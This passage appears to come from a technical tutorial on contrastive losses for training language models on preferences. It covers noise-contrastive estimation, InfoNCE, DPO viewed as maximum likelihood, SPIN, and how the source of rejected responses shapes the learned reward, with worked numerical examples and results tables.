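The softmax includes y0 among the weighted responses, and at the true rewards its weights are right on average for any N. With one negative, examples in which C is the preferred response contribute 0.280 to its average weight, and those in which C appears only as the negative contribute 0.054, for a total of 1/3. The weights must be right on average because they are the correct probabilities from Bayes' rule, which match frequencies in the long run. The upward and downward pushes therefore cancel at the true rewards, so training can settle there.

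Away from the true rewards, the softmax gradient differs from the maximum likelihood gradient. If all rewards are equal, as at the start of DPO, the average softmax step with N negatives points in the same direction as the maximum likelihood step but is N/(N+1) times as long, or half as long with a single negative. A larger N therefore brings the training steps closer to those of maximum likelihood without changing the optimum.

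Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, prove this in general. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent the true conditional distribution. The parameter settings that minimise the average softmax loss are then exactly those that reproduce this distribution. Theorem 4.2 shows that, with any fixed number of negatives (at least one), the estimated distribution converges to the true one as the number of training examples increases, so the estimator is consistent.

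The theorems assume finite sets of prompts and responses, which a length limit guarantees. They also assume that the scores vary continuously with the parameters, that the best parameters lie inside a bounded region, and that the sampling distribution q can produce every response. Ma and Collins use the same q for every prompt, but their argument works separately for each prompt x, so q can depend on x.

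Consistency concerns very large datasets, so it doesn't guarantee that one negative will work as well as a hundred on a small dataset. Ma and Collins have a separate theorem on how the estimate becomes more precise as N increases.

### Correcting for the sampling distribution

A developer may want a score that does not depend on the baseline. Ma and Collins define an absolute score s(x,y) whose exponential is proportional to the target probability itself:

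p(y|x) = exp s(x,y) / Σ exp s(x,y′), summing over every possible response y′.

The ratio p/q in the Bayes derivation is then exp(s − log q) divided by a constant, so the correct softmax uses s(x,y) − log q(y|x) in place of r(x,y). The model fits s, and the training code subtracts log q from each candidate's score, including the preferred response's.

In the three-response example, the values of −log q are 0.51 for A, 1.20 for B and 2.30 for C. Their exponentials are 1.67, 3.33 and 10, in the ratio 1 : 2 : 6. Subtracting log q alone accounts for C's six wins out of seven against A, so the model can fit the data with the same s for all three responses. The softmax of these equal scores is uniform, which matches the target.

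A similar correction works when the reward should be relative to q but the negatives come from another distribution, q′. The score in the softmax becomes r(x,y) + log q(y|x) − log q′(y|x). With uniform negatives, q′ is the same for every response. At the true rewards, q × exp r is 0.6 for every response, so the corrected scores are all equal, which matches the equal win rates in the data. Training on the same examples that gave equal rewards before now gives exp r in the ratio 1 : 2 : 6.

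The correction requires the probability of every response under the distribution that produced the negatives. A language model can compute this for its own samples, but nobody can compute it for answers from unknown sources. The correction also becomes extreme for long responses. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the log probability of a 100-token response is −69 and that of a 200-token response is −139. Subtracting these from absolute scores multiplies the odds of the longer response by about 10^30, and a reward model would have to learn equally extreme scores to compensate. Learning r relative to q avoids this problem. Using a language model's log probability as the score also avoids it, because log q then cancels most of the score.

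### From noise-contrastive estimation to InfoNCE

The normalising constant was a problem before preference training. *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling* (2014) explains how it arose in language models that predict one word at a time. To turn scores into probabilities, these models must sum over the whole vocabulary at every training step. The classic remedy was importance sampling, which Bengio and Senécal applied to neural language models in 2003.

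Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, replaced the sum with a classification problem. They mixed real data with artificial noise from a known distribution and trained a logistic regression to tell them apart, using the model's log density inside the regression. The method is consistent and works for models whose probabilities do not add up to one. In this original, binary form, the classifier looks at one item at a time. With N noise samples for each real item, the probability that a response is real is

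p(y|x) / [p(y|x) + N q(y|x)] = exp r(x,y) / [exp r(x,y) + N Z(x)].

Here Z(x) doesn't cancel, so the model has to learn log Z(x) as an extra parameter. This is easy for a single distribution, but a language model has a different distribution for every context and would need a separate constant for each.

In *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2012), Mnih and Teh used the binary form as a more stable alternative to importance sampling, whose weights can grow without limit. They found it impractical to have a separate constant for every context, so they set all the constants to zero. Ma and Collins point out that this worked well but had no justification at the time.

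The binary loss can give wrong probabilities when the normalising constant varies between inputs. Ma and Collins constructed an example with two inputs and two labels, in which the true constants are 4 and 6. The binary loss treats them as equal, so it puts the probability of one label at 0.30 even with unlimited data. The ranking form recovers the correct value, 0.25.

This inconsistency seems to do little harm in practice when the network is flexible. In tests by Ma and Collins on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the binary form did better than the ranking form on all three sizes of network. With 1,600 negatives per word, its perplexities (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) were 104.8, 81.5 and 75.9, compared with 110.6, 81.7 and 77.5 for the ranking form. Ma and Collins suggest that the networks had learned to keep the constant nearly the same in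 every context. When they added a penalty that encouraged this, the ranking form did better on the two larger networks. So a loss that is guaranteed to be consistent does not always work best on a limited dataset.

Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) brought the ranking form into language modelling in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, using a vocabulary of 793,471 words. Their loss, which engineers call sampled softmax, trains the model to identify the true next word in a set of otherwise randomly sampled words, with log q subtracted from each score. They presented it as a form of importance sampling and argued that it might work better than the binary form because it ties the updates of the candidates together. Ma and Collins showed that the method is better than the comparison with importance sampling suggests, since importance sampling of the gradient is biased for any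 finite number of samples. The method reduces computation only during training, because the model must still sum over all the words to report actual probabilities.

Word2vec, a method for learning to represent words as vectors, uses the binary form without subtracting log q. According to Ma and Collins, the product of two word vectors then estimates, up to a constant, how much more often the words occur together than the noise distribution would predict. This is the log ratio from the three-response example, and it suits word2vec because the method is used to find associations between words and doesn't require probabilities.

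van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, made the same choice with the ranking form. They trained networks to recognise the true continuation of a recording, image or text among samples from elsewhere in the data, and named the loss InfoNCE. With context c and continuation z, the best score is proportional to p(z|c)/p(z), whatever the number of negatives. The ordinary frequency of z serves as the baseline, so a continuation scores highly only if the context makes it more likely than usual.

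van den Oord and colleagues also showed that log(N+1) minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between context and continuation, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The bound gets tighter as N grows. For representation learning, the ratio was the goal in itself. Preference training has to turn the ratio back into a policy, which requires knowing the baseline.

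### DPO as maximum likelihood

The likelihood reading carries over to DPO if its implied rewards take the place of r. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, develop this view. They define a model

q(y|x) [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^β / Z(x),

where π is the policy in training, and fit it by maximum likelihood to the preferred responses. Estimating Z(x) from the preferred response and the samples from q gives the softmax loss with DPO scores, or the DPO loss itself when N = 1. On this account, rejected responses matter because they help estimate a constant, and the quality of the estimate becomes a criterion for choosing them. The paper uses this to motivate MC-PO, an algorithm that favours rejected responses with high scores under the current policy.

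The constant is surprisingly simple in one case. If the rejected responses come from the reference policy and β = 1, then

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) × π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) = 1,

because the policy's probabilities add up to one. The exact loss is −log π(y0|x) + log π_ref(y0|x). Its second part doesn't depend on the policy, so what remains is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which raises the probability of the preferred response. As the number of negatives grows, Ẑ(x) approaches 1, and the softmax loss, after subtracting log(N+1), approaches fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone.

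For a language model, the sampled negatives estimate a normalising constant that is already known, because the model normalises its own probabilities token by token. By the consistency theorem, the softmax loss with one negative and fine-tuning with none both lead to the target distribution, but sampling adds noise during training. The estimate is much more useful for a separate reward model, which has no built-in normalisation.

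The noise can be large once the policy has moved away from the reference. Suppose training has shifted half of the policy's probability to responses that the reference policy produces once in a thousand samples. The ratio π/π_ref averages 500 for these responses and about 0.5 for the rest. About 99% of sets of ten negatives contain none of these responses, and the average ratio over the negatives is then about 0.5 instead of its expected value of 1.

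When β differs from 1, the exact constant is Σ π_ref(y|x)^(1−β) π(y|x)^β. It equals 1 when the policy matches the reference. Once the policy moves away, it falls below 1 for β between 0 and 1 and rises above 1 for larger β. The limit with many negatives is then no longer ordinary fine-tuning, and the learned policy changes too. Setting β log(π/π_ref) equal to the log ratio of target to baseline, with q = π_ref, gives

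π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) [p(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^(1/β).

Applied to the three-response example, with a reference policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a uniform target, this formula gives the following results.

| β | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the policy gives C a probability above 99.99%, although only a third of the preferred responses were C. This is a large error if those responses were demonstrations to imitate, but it is correct if r measures how good each response is, since the policy then maximises r with a weak penalty for leaving the reference. The loss formula is the same in both cases, so a developer has to decide which one applies based on where the data came from.

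Drawing the negatives from a baseline q other than the reference policy causes a different distortion. With β = 1, the learned policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × p(y|x)/q(y|x), so it matches the target p only if q equals π_ref. In the example, uniform negatives leave the policy at the reference, as they did in two-stage training. Scoring responses by log π(y|x) − log q(y|x) removes the distortion. This is the correction of Ma and Collins, with the policy's log probability as the absolute score. DPO's score makes the same correction when β = 1 and the negatives come from the reference policy.

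The experiments in the 2025 paper only partly satisfy these conditions. One set used Nectar, a dataset in which different language models wrote seven responses to each prompt, so the rejected responses did not come from the reference policy. In another set, Chen and colleagues generated all the responses with the model they later trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is much closer to the theory, but they sampled at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and temperatures below 1 make a model's likely tokens even more likely. In both sets, they took the top-ranked response as the preferred one rather than drawing it from a target distribution.

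They also prove that the estimated gradient of log Z(x) is unbiased when y0 comes from the current model instead of the target, and say this explains why online methods, which keep generating new responses during training, do better than methods with fixed data. The proposition only weakly supports that explanation. If y0 is a plain draw from the current model, the average upward and downward pushes on the scores cancel, so the whole loss has an average gradient of zero and the policy would learn nothing. Their online algorithm learns because it generates several responses and keeps the most preferred one as y0. This selection supplies the preference information but breaks the condition under which the gradient is unbiased.

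## Rejected responses that were judged and rejected responses that were only sampled

Preference data consist of a prompt, a preferred response and one or more rejected ones, but responses can be labelled rejected for different reasons. A judge may have read the response and turned it down, a person may have passed over it among thousands of other options, or a language model may have generated it without anyone reading it. The softmax loss can be used in all three cases, but the baseline q matters differently in each. A developer who confuses them can learn the wrong reward even when minimising the correct formula.

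### A judge who sees every response

Suppose a judge reads all N+1 responses and picks one by Luce's rule. The joint probability of the responses and the choice is the probability of drawing the responses times the probability of the choice given them. The log-likelihood is therefore a sum of two terms, and only the second contains r, so maximum likelihood gives the softmax loss for any q.

In this example, exp r = (1, 2, 6) describes a judge's preferences among the same three responses, A, B and C. Pairs containing both A and C make up 12% of all pairs if responses are drawn from q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and 22% if they are drawn uniformly. C wins six out of seven of these comparisons in both cases, so the model learns the same rewards. With unjudged negatives, the same change from q to a uniform distribution made all three rewards equal.

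Ziegler and colleagues used this freedom when checking progress during training. They showed labellers two responses from the reference policy and two from the current policy, then reused the choices as training data for the reward model. This mixture would violate the assumptions of the Bayes derivation for unjudged samples, but it does no harm when a labeller has compared all four responses.

The baseline still determines which comparisons the data contain, and a reward model learns little about responses that q rarely produces. On one summarisation task, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting choices on new samples as the policy changed. In 71% of comparisons, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's samples. On the style tasks, the two approaches did about equally well.

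*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) shows that if a judge follows Luce's rule, the optimal reward is the log of that judge's implicit preference distribution, plus a constant. In the example, this distribution is 1/9 for A, 2/9 for B and 2/3 for C. These are the rates at which the judge would choose each response if offered all three.

### A choice from a very large set

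Economists faced the problem of sampled negatives long before anyone trained reward models. A household may choose one dwelling out of tens of thousands. A researcher can observe that choice, but often can't practically collect data on every other dwelling and compute a softmax over all of them. McFadden (1978), in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, showed that a sample of the unchosen dwellings is enough if households choose by Luce's rule.

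Let s(x,y) be the utility of option y to household x, so the probability of choosing y from the full set is proportional to exp s(x,y). The researcher forms a small set D from the chosen option and some others. Let P(D|y) be the probability of ending up with D if the household had chosen y. By Bayes' rule, the probability that y was the choice, given D, is

exp[s(x,y) + log P(D|y)] / Σ exp[s(x,y′) + log P(D|y′)], with y′ running over D.

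The sum over the full set cancels, just as Z(x) did in the derivation of ranking NCE. Maximising this modified likelihood gives consistent estimates. McFadden requires P(D|y) to be positive for every option y in D, which he calls positive conditioning. Without this condition, some sets could arise from only one choice, and we would learn nothing about preferences from seeing that choice.

The correction term cancels if P(D|y) is the same for every option in D, which McFadden calls uniform conditioning. This condition holds when the researcher draws the unchosen options at random with equal probabilities. For example, with J dwellings and one sampled alternative, P(D|y) is 1/(J−1) for both members of D.

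Sampling by category usually requires the correction. Suppose a city has 900 flats and 100 houses, and D always contains one of each. If the household chose the flat, the researcher drew this particular house with probability 1/100. If it chose the house, the researcher drew this particular flat with probability 1/900. The flat's score therefore needs an extra log 9, or about 2.2, relative to the house's. Even if households liked all dwellings equally, nine out of ten would choose a flat because there are more of them, and a researcher using an uncorrected model would wrongly infer a strong taste for flats. McFadden notes that a separate constant for each category can absorb the missing term, but the constants then need careful interpretation.

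*Practical solutions for sampling alternatives in large-scale models* (Daly, Hess and Dekker, 2014) gives the correction for unequal sampling probabilities q(y). The chosen option is always in D, so the researcher draws only the others. This makes P(D|y) proportional to 1/q(y), and the corrected score is s(x,y) − log q(y), as in ranking NCE. Suppose a person chooses A, B and C with probabilities 1/9, 2/9 and 2/3, and the researcher draws one negative from q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The uncorrected softmax then gives strengths in the ratio 1 : 4 : 36, while the corrected one gives the true ratio, 1 : 2 : 6.

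This result relies heavily on Luce's rule. Guevara and Ben-Akiva point out that large sets of options easily violate its assumptions, since nearby dwellings tend to share features that the researcher doesn't observe. Suppose a person likes A and B equally, but B has an exact copy, B′, and the person treats B and B′ as a single option. The person then picks A half the time and each copy a quarter of the time. A researcher who samples one alternative at random will find that the person chose A in two-thirds of the sets containing A and B, and will conclude that A is twice as attractive. Daly and colleagues add that a softmax over the full set, with no sampling, would also misrepresent behaviour in such cases.

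Near-copies are common in language because most answers have thousands of paraphrases. Treating a written answer as a choice from all possible texts would make s(x,y) the log probability that a person writes exactly those words, plus a constant. This would penalise answers that can be phrased equally well in many ways, which is another reason to measure demonstrations relative to a language model.

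### Demonstrations against the model's own samples

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed SPIN, a method that needs no judge, in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The preferred response is a demonstration from an existing dataset, and the rejected one is a sample from the current model.

SPIN's derivation starts from a scoring function that separates demonstrations from samples, and the substitution used in DPO turns it into a loss on the policy. With the logistic function, this is the DPO loss with the current model as the reference policy. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) describes SPIN this way. The trained model then generates new negatives and becomes the reference policy for the next round.

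The model again learns the log ratio of the two distributions that produced these pairs. An appendix to *RLVF* (2024), a paper on training with verbal feedback, shows that such pairs still fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In a simulation with 100 possible actions and 100 million pairs, the fitted reward matched the log ratio. A good fit to the Bradley–Terry model is therefore not evidence that a reward measures quality, because the data fit just as well when no one has compared the responses.

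For SPIN, the demonstrations follow a distribution p, and Chen and colleagues prove that the optimal policy after round t+1 is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) [p(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]^(1/β).

This is the formula that DPO gave for unjudged negatives, now applied repeatedly. Dividing both sides by p shows how the error changes in each round:

π_{t+1}/p ∝ (π_t/p)^(1 − 1/β).

At β = 1 the exponent is zero, so one round reaches p. At β = 2 the exponent is 1/2, and each round halves the remaining error in the log odds. At β = 0.1 the exponent is −9, so each round overshoots, which reverses the error and makes it nine times as large. In the three-response example, where the first round gives nearly all the probability to C, the second would give nearly all of it to A. If every round reached its optimum, SPIN would converge only for β above 1/2.

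Chen and colleagues prove that training can stop at p, and they advise increasing β as the policy approaches p. In practice, they trained for only two epochs per round, which probably moves the policy much less than the formula predicts. They also reused each round's samples in the next, so some negatives came from a model older than the reference policy.

SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The model had already been fine-tuned on the same dataset, and two further passes of ordinary fine-tuning added no more than about one point. After its first round, SPIN already matched a model trained with DPO on 62,000 judged pairs. The demonstrations, which the paper calls human data, came from dialogues generated with OpenAI's models.

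The gain is puzzling if the goal is to match the demonstrations, because ordinary fine-tuning has the same goal and uses the same data. The gain may arise because a small β pushes the policy past the demonstrations, away from its own earlier mistakes. Chen and colleagues say that a fixed set of demonstrations caps performance, but this follows only if the policy settles at p.

### When a judge's winner becomes a draw from the target

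A judge's choices begin to resemble draws from the target distribution as the number of responses grows. Suppose that a judge picks by Luce's rule from N+1 responses drawn from q, and that a dataset keeps only the winner. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derived the winner's distribution. In this notation it is

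q(y|x) × E{ (N+1) exp r(x,y) / [exp r(x,y) + exp r(x,y1) + … + exp r(x,yN)] },

where E is the average over N independent draws from q. As N grows, the denominator divided by N+1 approaches Z(x), so the winner's distribution approaches q(y|x) exp r(x,y) / Z(x), the target distribution.

The factor that multiplies q is always smaller than N+1. With pairs, a response is therefore always less than twice as common among the winners as it is in q. C makes up 10% of q and a third of the target, so pairs couldn't raise it to its target share even if the judge always chose it. The table gives exact results for the three-response example.

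| Responses the judge sees | Share of A among winners | Share of B | Share of C | exp r learned from winners and fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 1 : 1.4 : 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 1 : 1.7 : 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1 : 1.9 : 4.5 |
| Limit of many | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 : 2 : 6 |

The last column matters for anyone who wants more negatives without collecting more judgements. If the loser of a judged pair is discarded and the winner is set against fresh samples from q, the model learns the log ratio of the winner's distribution to q, and exp r comes out as 1 : 1.4 : 1.9. Training on the original judged pairs would give the correct 1 : 2 : 6. Multiplying the learned rewards by a constant can't correct the error, because the gaps shrink by different proportions: about half between A and B, and nearly two-thirds between A and C.

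Keeping the judged loser and adding a fresh sample also makes the softmax probabilities wrong. Suppose the three responses are A, another copy of A, and C. At the true rewards, the softmax gives C a probability of 6/8, or 75%. But C is the unjudged sample a third of the time, and then it can't be the preferred response. Otherwise it is judged against A and wins with probability 6/7, so C is the preferred response only 57% of the time overall. A developer who has judged pairs should either use the pairwise loss on those pairs alone or have the judge look at the extra responses too.

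Some public datasets contain only preferred responses. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each request, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones users chose to enlarge. The second row of the table shows how far such data can be from the target.

Ferbach and colleagues studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on the responses people prefer among its own samples. If people choose from very many samples, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t, so the model gradually concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends this analysis to people with different preferences.

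### Sampled responses that are better than the preferred one

A judge who compares two responses and picks the worse one makes a labelling error. Luce's rule allows for such errors. The worse response, A, beats C in one comparison out of seven, and with enough data the other six outweigh it.

When nobody has compared the responses, a rejected response can easily be better than the preferred one. Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers preferred summaries from the trained models to human-written reference summaries, although the labellers may have relied on simple shortcuts such as checking for copied sentences. Pairs that treated the reference summaries as preferred and the models' summaries as rejected would have contradicted the labellers' choices more than half the time.

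These pairs are not errors if the goal is to estimate a density ratio. A response that the model writes often and demonstrators write rarely should get a low r, however good it is. In one example from the SPIN paper, the prompt asks how people in Southampton commute. The demonstration admits it has no current data and says buses have historically been the most popular choice. The original model invented precise percentages. After one round of training, the model also admitted it had no current data, and it described more ways to travel than the demonstration did. This answer is arguably the best of the three, but the next round of SPIN would use it as a rejected response.

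Xie (2026), in *FormulaSPIN*, tried to correct for good negatives in a setting where a program can check them. The task is to write a spreadsheet formula from a description. Two formulas such as SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 give the same result, but plain SPIN lowers the probability of whichever one the model happened to generate. Xie's method runs the generated formula and the reference on the same table and weights each pair by the outcome:

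- A formula with the wrong result gets a weight of 1.
- A different formula with the right result gets a weight between 0 and 0.25, which increases as wrong results become rarer.
- An exact copy of the reference, or a formula that fails to run, gets a weight of 0.

The method matched 74.9% of test formulas exactly and produced the right result for 87.1%, which are 6.7 and 6.0 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

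Xie argues that plain SPIN produces contradictory gradients when two correct formulas swap roles between examples, but this is not necessarily a fault. With the density-ratio loss, these gradients cancel on average once the model uses each form as often as the references do. The weights don't change that optimum for correct formulas, because a pair of equivalent formulas gets the same weight whichever one is the reference. The weights probably help mainly by reducing noise during training, so that more of each update goes to formulas that are wrong.

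Suppose a developer instead filters by quality, discarding every sample that a reward model scores above the demonstration. Of any two responses, only the higher-scoring one can then appear as the preferred response. Training no longer estimates a density ratio and keeps widening the gap between the two, as it did with the fixed order from GPT-4's scores. This may be what the developer wants, but the reward model is then judging the responses, so the result depends on how good its scores are.

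Another concern is that a sample may be identical to the demonstration. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPACE* that the SPIN loss is then constant, so every parameter setting is equally good. They blame this for SPIN's instability, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) analyses the same case. The argument seems too strong for long answers, because even a model that matches the distribution of demonstrations perfectly will rarely reproduce one word for word, and the loss still has a well-defined minimum when the responses differ.

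*SPACE* addresses this problem by using binary noise-contrastive estimation, which scores each response separately. This method is usually complicated by an unknown normalizing constant, but not here, because a language model's probabilities already add up to one. Mistral-7B started with an average of 48.42 over ten benchmarks. With SPIN, the average peaked at 49.33 after three rounds and fell to 48.57 after five, while with SPACE it rose in every round and reached 52.43.

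SPACE also scores responses by the plain log ratio, equivalent to β = 1, and the formula for repeated rounds suggests that this alone would make training more stable. Over the five rounds, SPIN's scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were 38.3, 32.9, 40.3, 34.9 and 34.7. The early swings look like overshooting, though noise could also explain them. Comparing the two losses at the same β would show how much of the gain comes from scoring responses separately.

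## Where to draw the rejected responses from

SPIN takes its rejected responses from the model in training. A developer can also take them from the reference policy, from a pool of other models' responses, or from the answers to other prompts. These sources differ in how much computation they require and in how easily the model can distinguish their responses from the preferred one. When no judge has compared the responses, the choice of source also changes the learned reward.

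### Four sources

The reference policy is the simplest source. The developer samples from it once, before training, and can reuse the samples in every pass. DPO already computes each response's probability under this policy, so the developer also knows q. The learned reward is then relative to the policy that the second stage of RLHF starts from, so it needs no correction. The resulting model is a base distribution multiplied by an exponential. Dai and Du call this a residual energy-based model and consider it convenient when a good base distribution is available.

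The distribution q depends on the sampling settings. A common setting discards unlikely tokens at each step, which gives some responses zero probability. This violates the condition in Ma and Collins's theorems that q can produce every response.

The samples also become outdated as the policy improves and stops writing like the reference policy. Once the policy has moved far enough away, reducing a pairwise loss on data from the reference policy stops improving the RLHF objective (*Generalized Preference Optimization*, 2024, cited in Hong, Zhang and colleagues, *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, 2024).

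Sampling from the model being trained keeps the rejected responses close to the mistakes it currently makes. This source takes the most compute, because the developer has to keep generating new samples as the model changes. If the method needs judgements, each new batch must be judged too. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) describes one kind of automatic judge, a preference model that reads two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. Its training randomises the order of the responses, because such a model can otherwise learn to favour whichever comes first.

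*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) considers a process in which each model trains on preferences between two responses from the previous model. According to the paper, this process should approach the true model if the model family contains it and the outputs don't collapse onto a few responses. The paper does not claim that its estimator would work for realistic language models.

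If nobody judges the samples, q moves with the policy. Suppose the scores are DPO's, relative to a fixed reference policy, and the developer draws fresh negatives after every small step. The policy settles where β log(π/π_ref) equals log(p/π) plus a constant, which gives

π(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^(1/(1+β)) × π_ref(y|x)^(β/(1+β)).

In the three-response example, with a uniform target, a reference policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and β = 0.1, training on fresh negatives sampled from the current policy gives a policy of (0.36, 0.34, 0.30). With negatives from the reference policy, the same β gave C a probability above 99.99%. Fresh negatives prevent this overshoot because a response that the policy starts to overproduce soon appears more often among the rejected ones.

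Public datasets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar offer a ready-made pool of responses from many models. Nobody can compute q for such a mixture. This is harmless if a judge has compared the responses. Otherwise, the reward partly measures which model wrote the response, because a phrase that is common among the preferred responses and rare in the pool raises the score whether or not it makes the response better. The pool may also be full of mistakes that the trained model never makes. One remedy is to give more weight to examples that the current policy is likely to produce. When Hong and colleagues added such weights to DPO, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.4% to 21.9%.

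Answers to other prompts are the easiest rejected responses to obtain, since the developer doesn't have to generate or judge anything. They still take computation, because the language model has to process each borrowed answer after the new prompt, in a separate pass.

If the borrowed answers are preferred responses, q is p(y), the distribution of preferred responses averaged over all prompts. The softmax then learns log [p(y|x)/p(y)], as in InfoNCE. This score measures how well an answer fits its prompt, but does not reward qualities that good answers share across prompts, such as clarity. It is also easy to learn, because an answer about tax law rarely fits a question about bread. A separate reward model soon gives such mismatched answers very low scores, and they then contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

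### Responses that q almost never produces

Any source will miss some responses, and the data then provide little information about their rewards. This is the problem of coverage. Suppose DPO has trained a policy to give A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each, and a fourth response, D, never appears in the data. Halving those three probabilities and giving D the remaining 1/2 leaves every ratio among A, B and C unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. Hong and colleagues prove more generally that the pairwise loss has no unique minimum if some response never appears in the data. The softmax loss has the same problem, because more samples of A, B and C provide no information about D.

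Rare responses cause a similar problem. Suppose q produces a certain kind of response once in 100,000 samples. A dataset of 60,000 prompts with one negative each has a 55% chance of containing no example of it. Suppose the reward model then overrates this kind of response by one point. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy for this reward multiplies the odds of such a response by e^10, or about 22,000, so these responses make up 18% of the policy's output. Ten negatives per prompt would supply six examples on average.

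*HPS* (2025), which proposes a method built on hard rejected responses, includes a bound that shows the same dependence on the data. If all rewards lie between −a and a, the curvature of the Plackett–Luce loss in any direction v of the parameters is at least

½ e^(−4a) × vᵀΣv,

where Σ measures how much the responses in the data differ in each direction. High curvature means that the data determine the reward precisely. In a direction in which the responses don't differ, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

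Some analyses need no separate assumption about coverage. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), for example, needs none when a judge compares sets of responses sampled from the reference policy. The optimal policy only reweights the reference policy, and bounded rewards limit how far the reweighting can go. But the limit can be extremely loose. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can make a response up to e^20 (almost 500 million) times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

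### Hard negatives and the gradient of log Z

In the likelihood reading, the rejected responses serve to estimate log Z(x). Differentiating log Z(x) gives

∇ log Z(x) = Σ [q(y|x) exp r(x,y) / Z(x)] ∇r(x,y).

The bracket is the probability of y under the current model, so the gradient is an average over the model's distribution. Samples from q represent that distribution poorly once the rewards differ. In the three-response example, C makes up 10% of draws from q but a third of the model's distribution when the rewards are right. A few high-scoring samples, called hard negatives, then account for a large part of the gradient.

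*Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) similarly shows that the bias of the softmax gradient vanishes if the average weight the loss gives each response matches that response's probability under the model. The paper interprets the search for hard negatives as an attempt to reduce this bias.

With q = π_ref and DPO's scores, the model's distribution is proportional to π_ref^(1−β) π^β. This equals the current policy at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it is usually much closer to the reference policy. The gradient argument therefore supports sampling DPO's negatives from the current policy only when β is near 1.

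Sampling directly from the model's distribution is difficult. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, approximates this sampling with a Markov chain, a series of random steps that would produce samples from the model if it ran for long enough. The chain starts from a real data point instead of a random one and takes only a few steps, often just one.

### MC-PO

MC-PO, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues proposed alongside their likelihood reading of DPO, uses one step of such a chain to choose the rejected response:

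1. Take a prompt, its preferred response y0 and L other candidates, in principle drawn from q.
2. Compute each candidate's reward under the current policy, r = β log(π/π_ref), and give it the weight exp r. (The paper writes exp(βr), because its r leaves out the factor β.)
3. Divide the weights by their total and draw one candidate with the resulting probabilities.
4. Use that candidate as the rejected response in the DPO loss, and update the policy.

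In the first worked example, the rejected responses scored 0.5, −1 and −3. MC-PO would choose them with probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. At the start of training all rewards are zero, so every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and with a small β the probabilities stay nearly equal for some time. At β = 0.1, one candidate's log ratio has to exceed another's by 10 before its probability is 2.7 times as high.

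The printed algorithm also gives a weight to y0, the preferred response, so the draw could return it. Chen and colleagues note that every selection rule gives the same result when there is only one rejected candidate, so the experiments seem to have excluded y0.

In their main tests on Nectar, they dropped the second-ranked of the seven responses to reduce noise and kept the five below it as candidates for rejected responses. Ordinary DPO used one of these five, chosen at random. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 for Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations, with Mistral Large as the judge. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs.

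| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one random candidate | 33.74 ± 2.51 | 60.25 ± 2.12 |
| DPO, pairs with every candidate | 34.18 ± 1.26 | 59.62 ± 1.04 |
| MC-PO | 35.84 ± 0.31 | 63.77 ± 0.81 |
| With a corrupted copy among the candidates: | | |
| DPO, always the corrupted copy | 1.08 ± 0.6 | 3.17 ± 0.9 |
| DPO, one random candidate | 23.62 ± 2.81 | 50.51 ± 5.59 |
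| MC-PO | 28.98 ± 1.34 | 58.09 ± 2.63 |

MC-PO's gain over ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval, 2.1 points, is smaller than the standard deviation across DPO's runs. The Arena-Hard gain of 3.5 points is a little more convincing, and both gains were larger when MC-PO used two or three selected negatives. MC-PO's results also varied less between runs. It took about 30% longer to train than ordinary DPO because it has to score the candidates. Pairing the preferred response with every candidate took four times as long as ordinary DPO and did worse than MC-PO.

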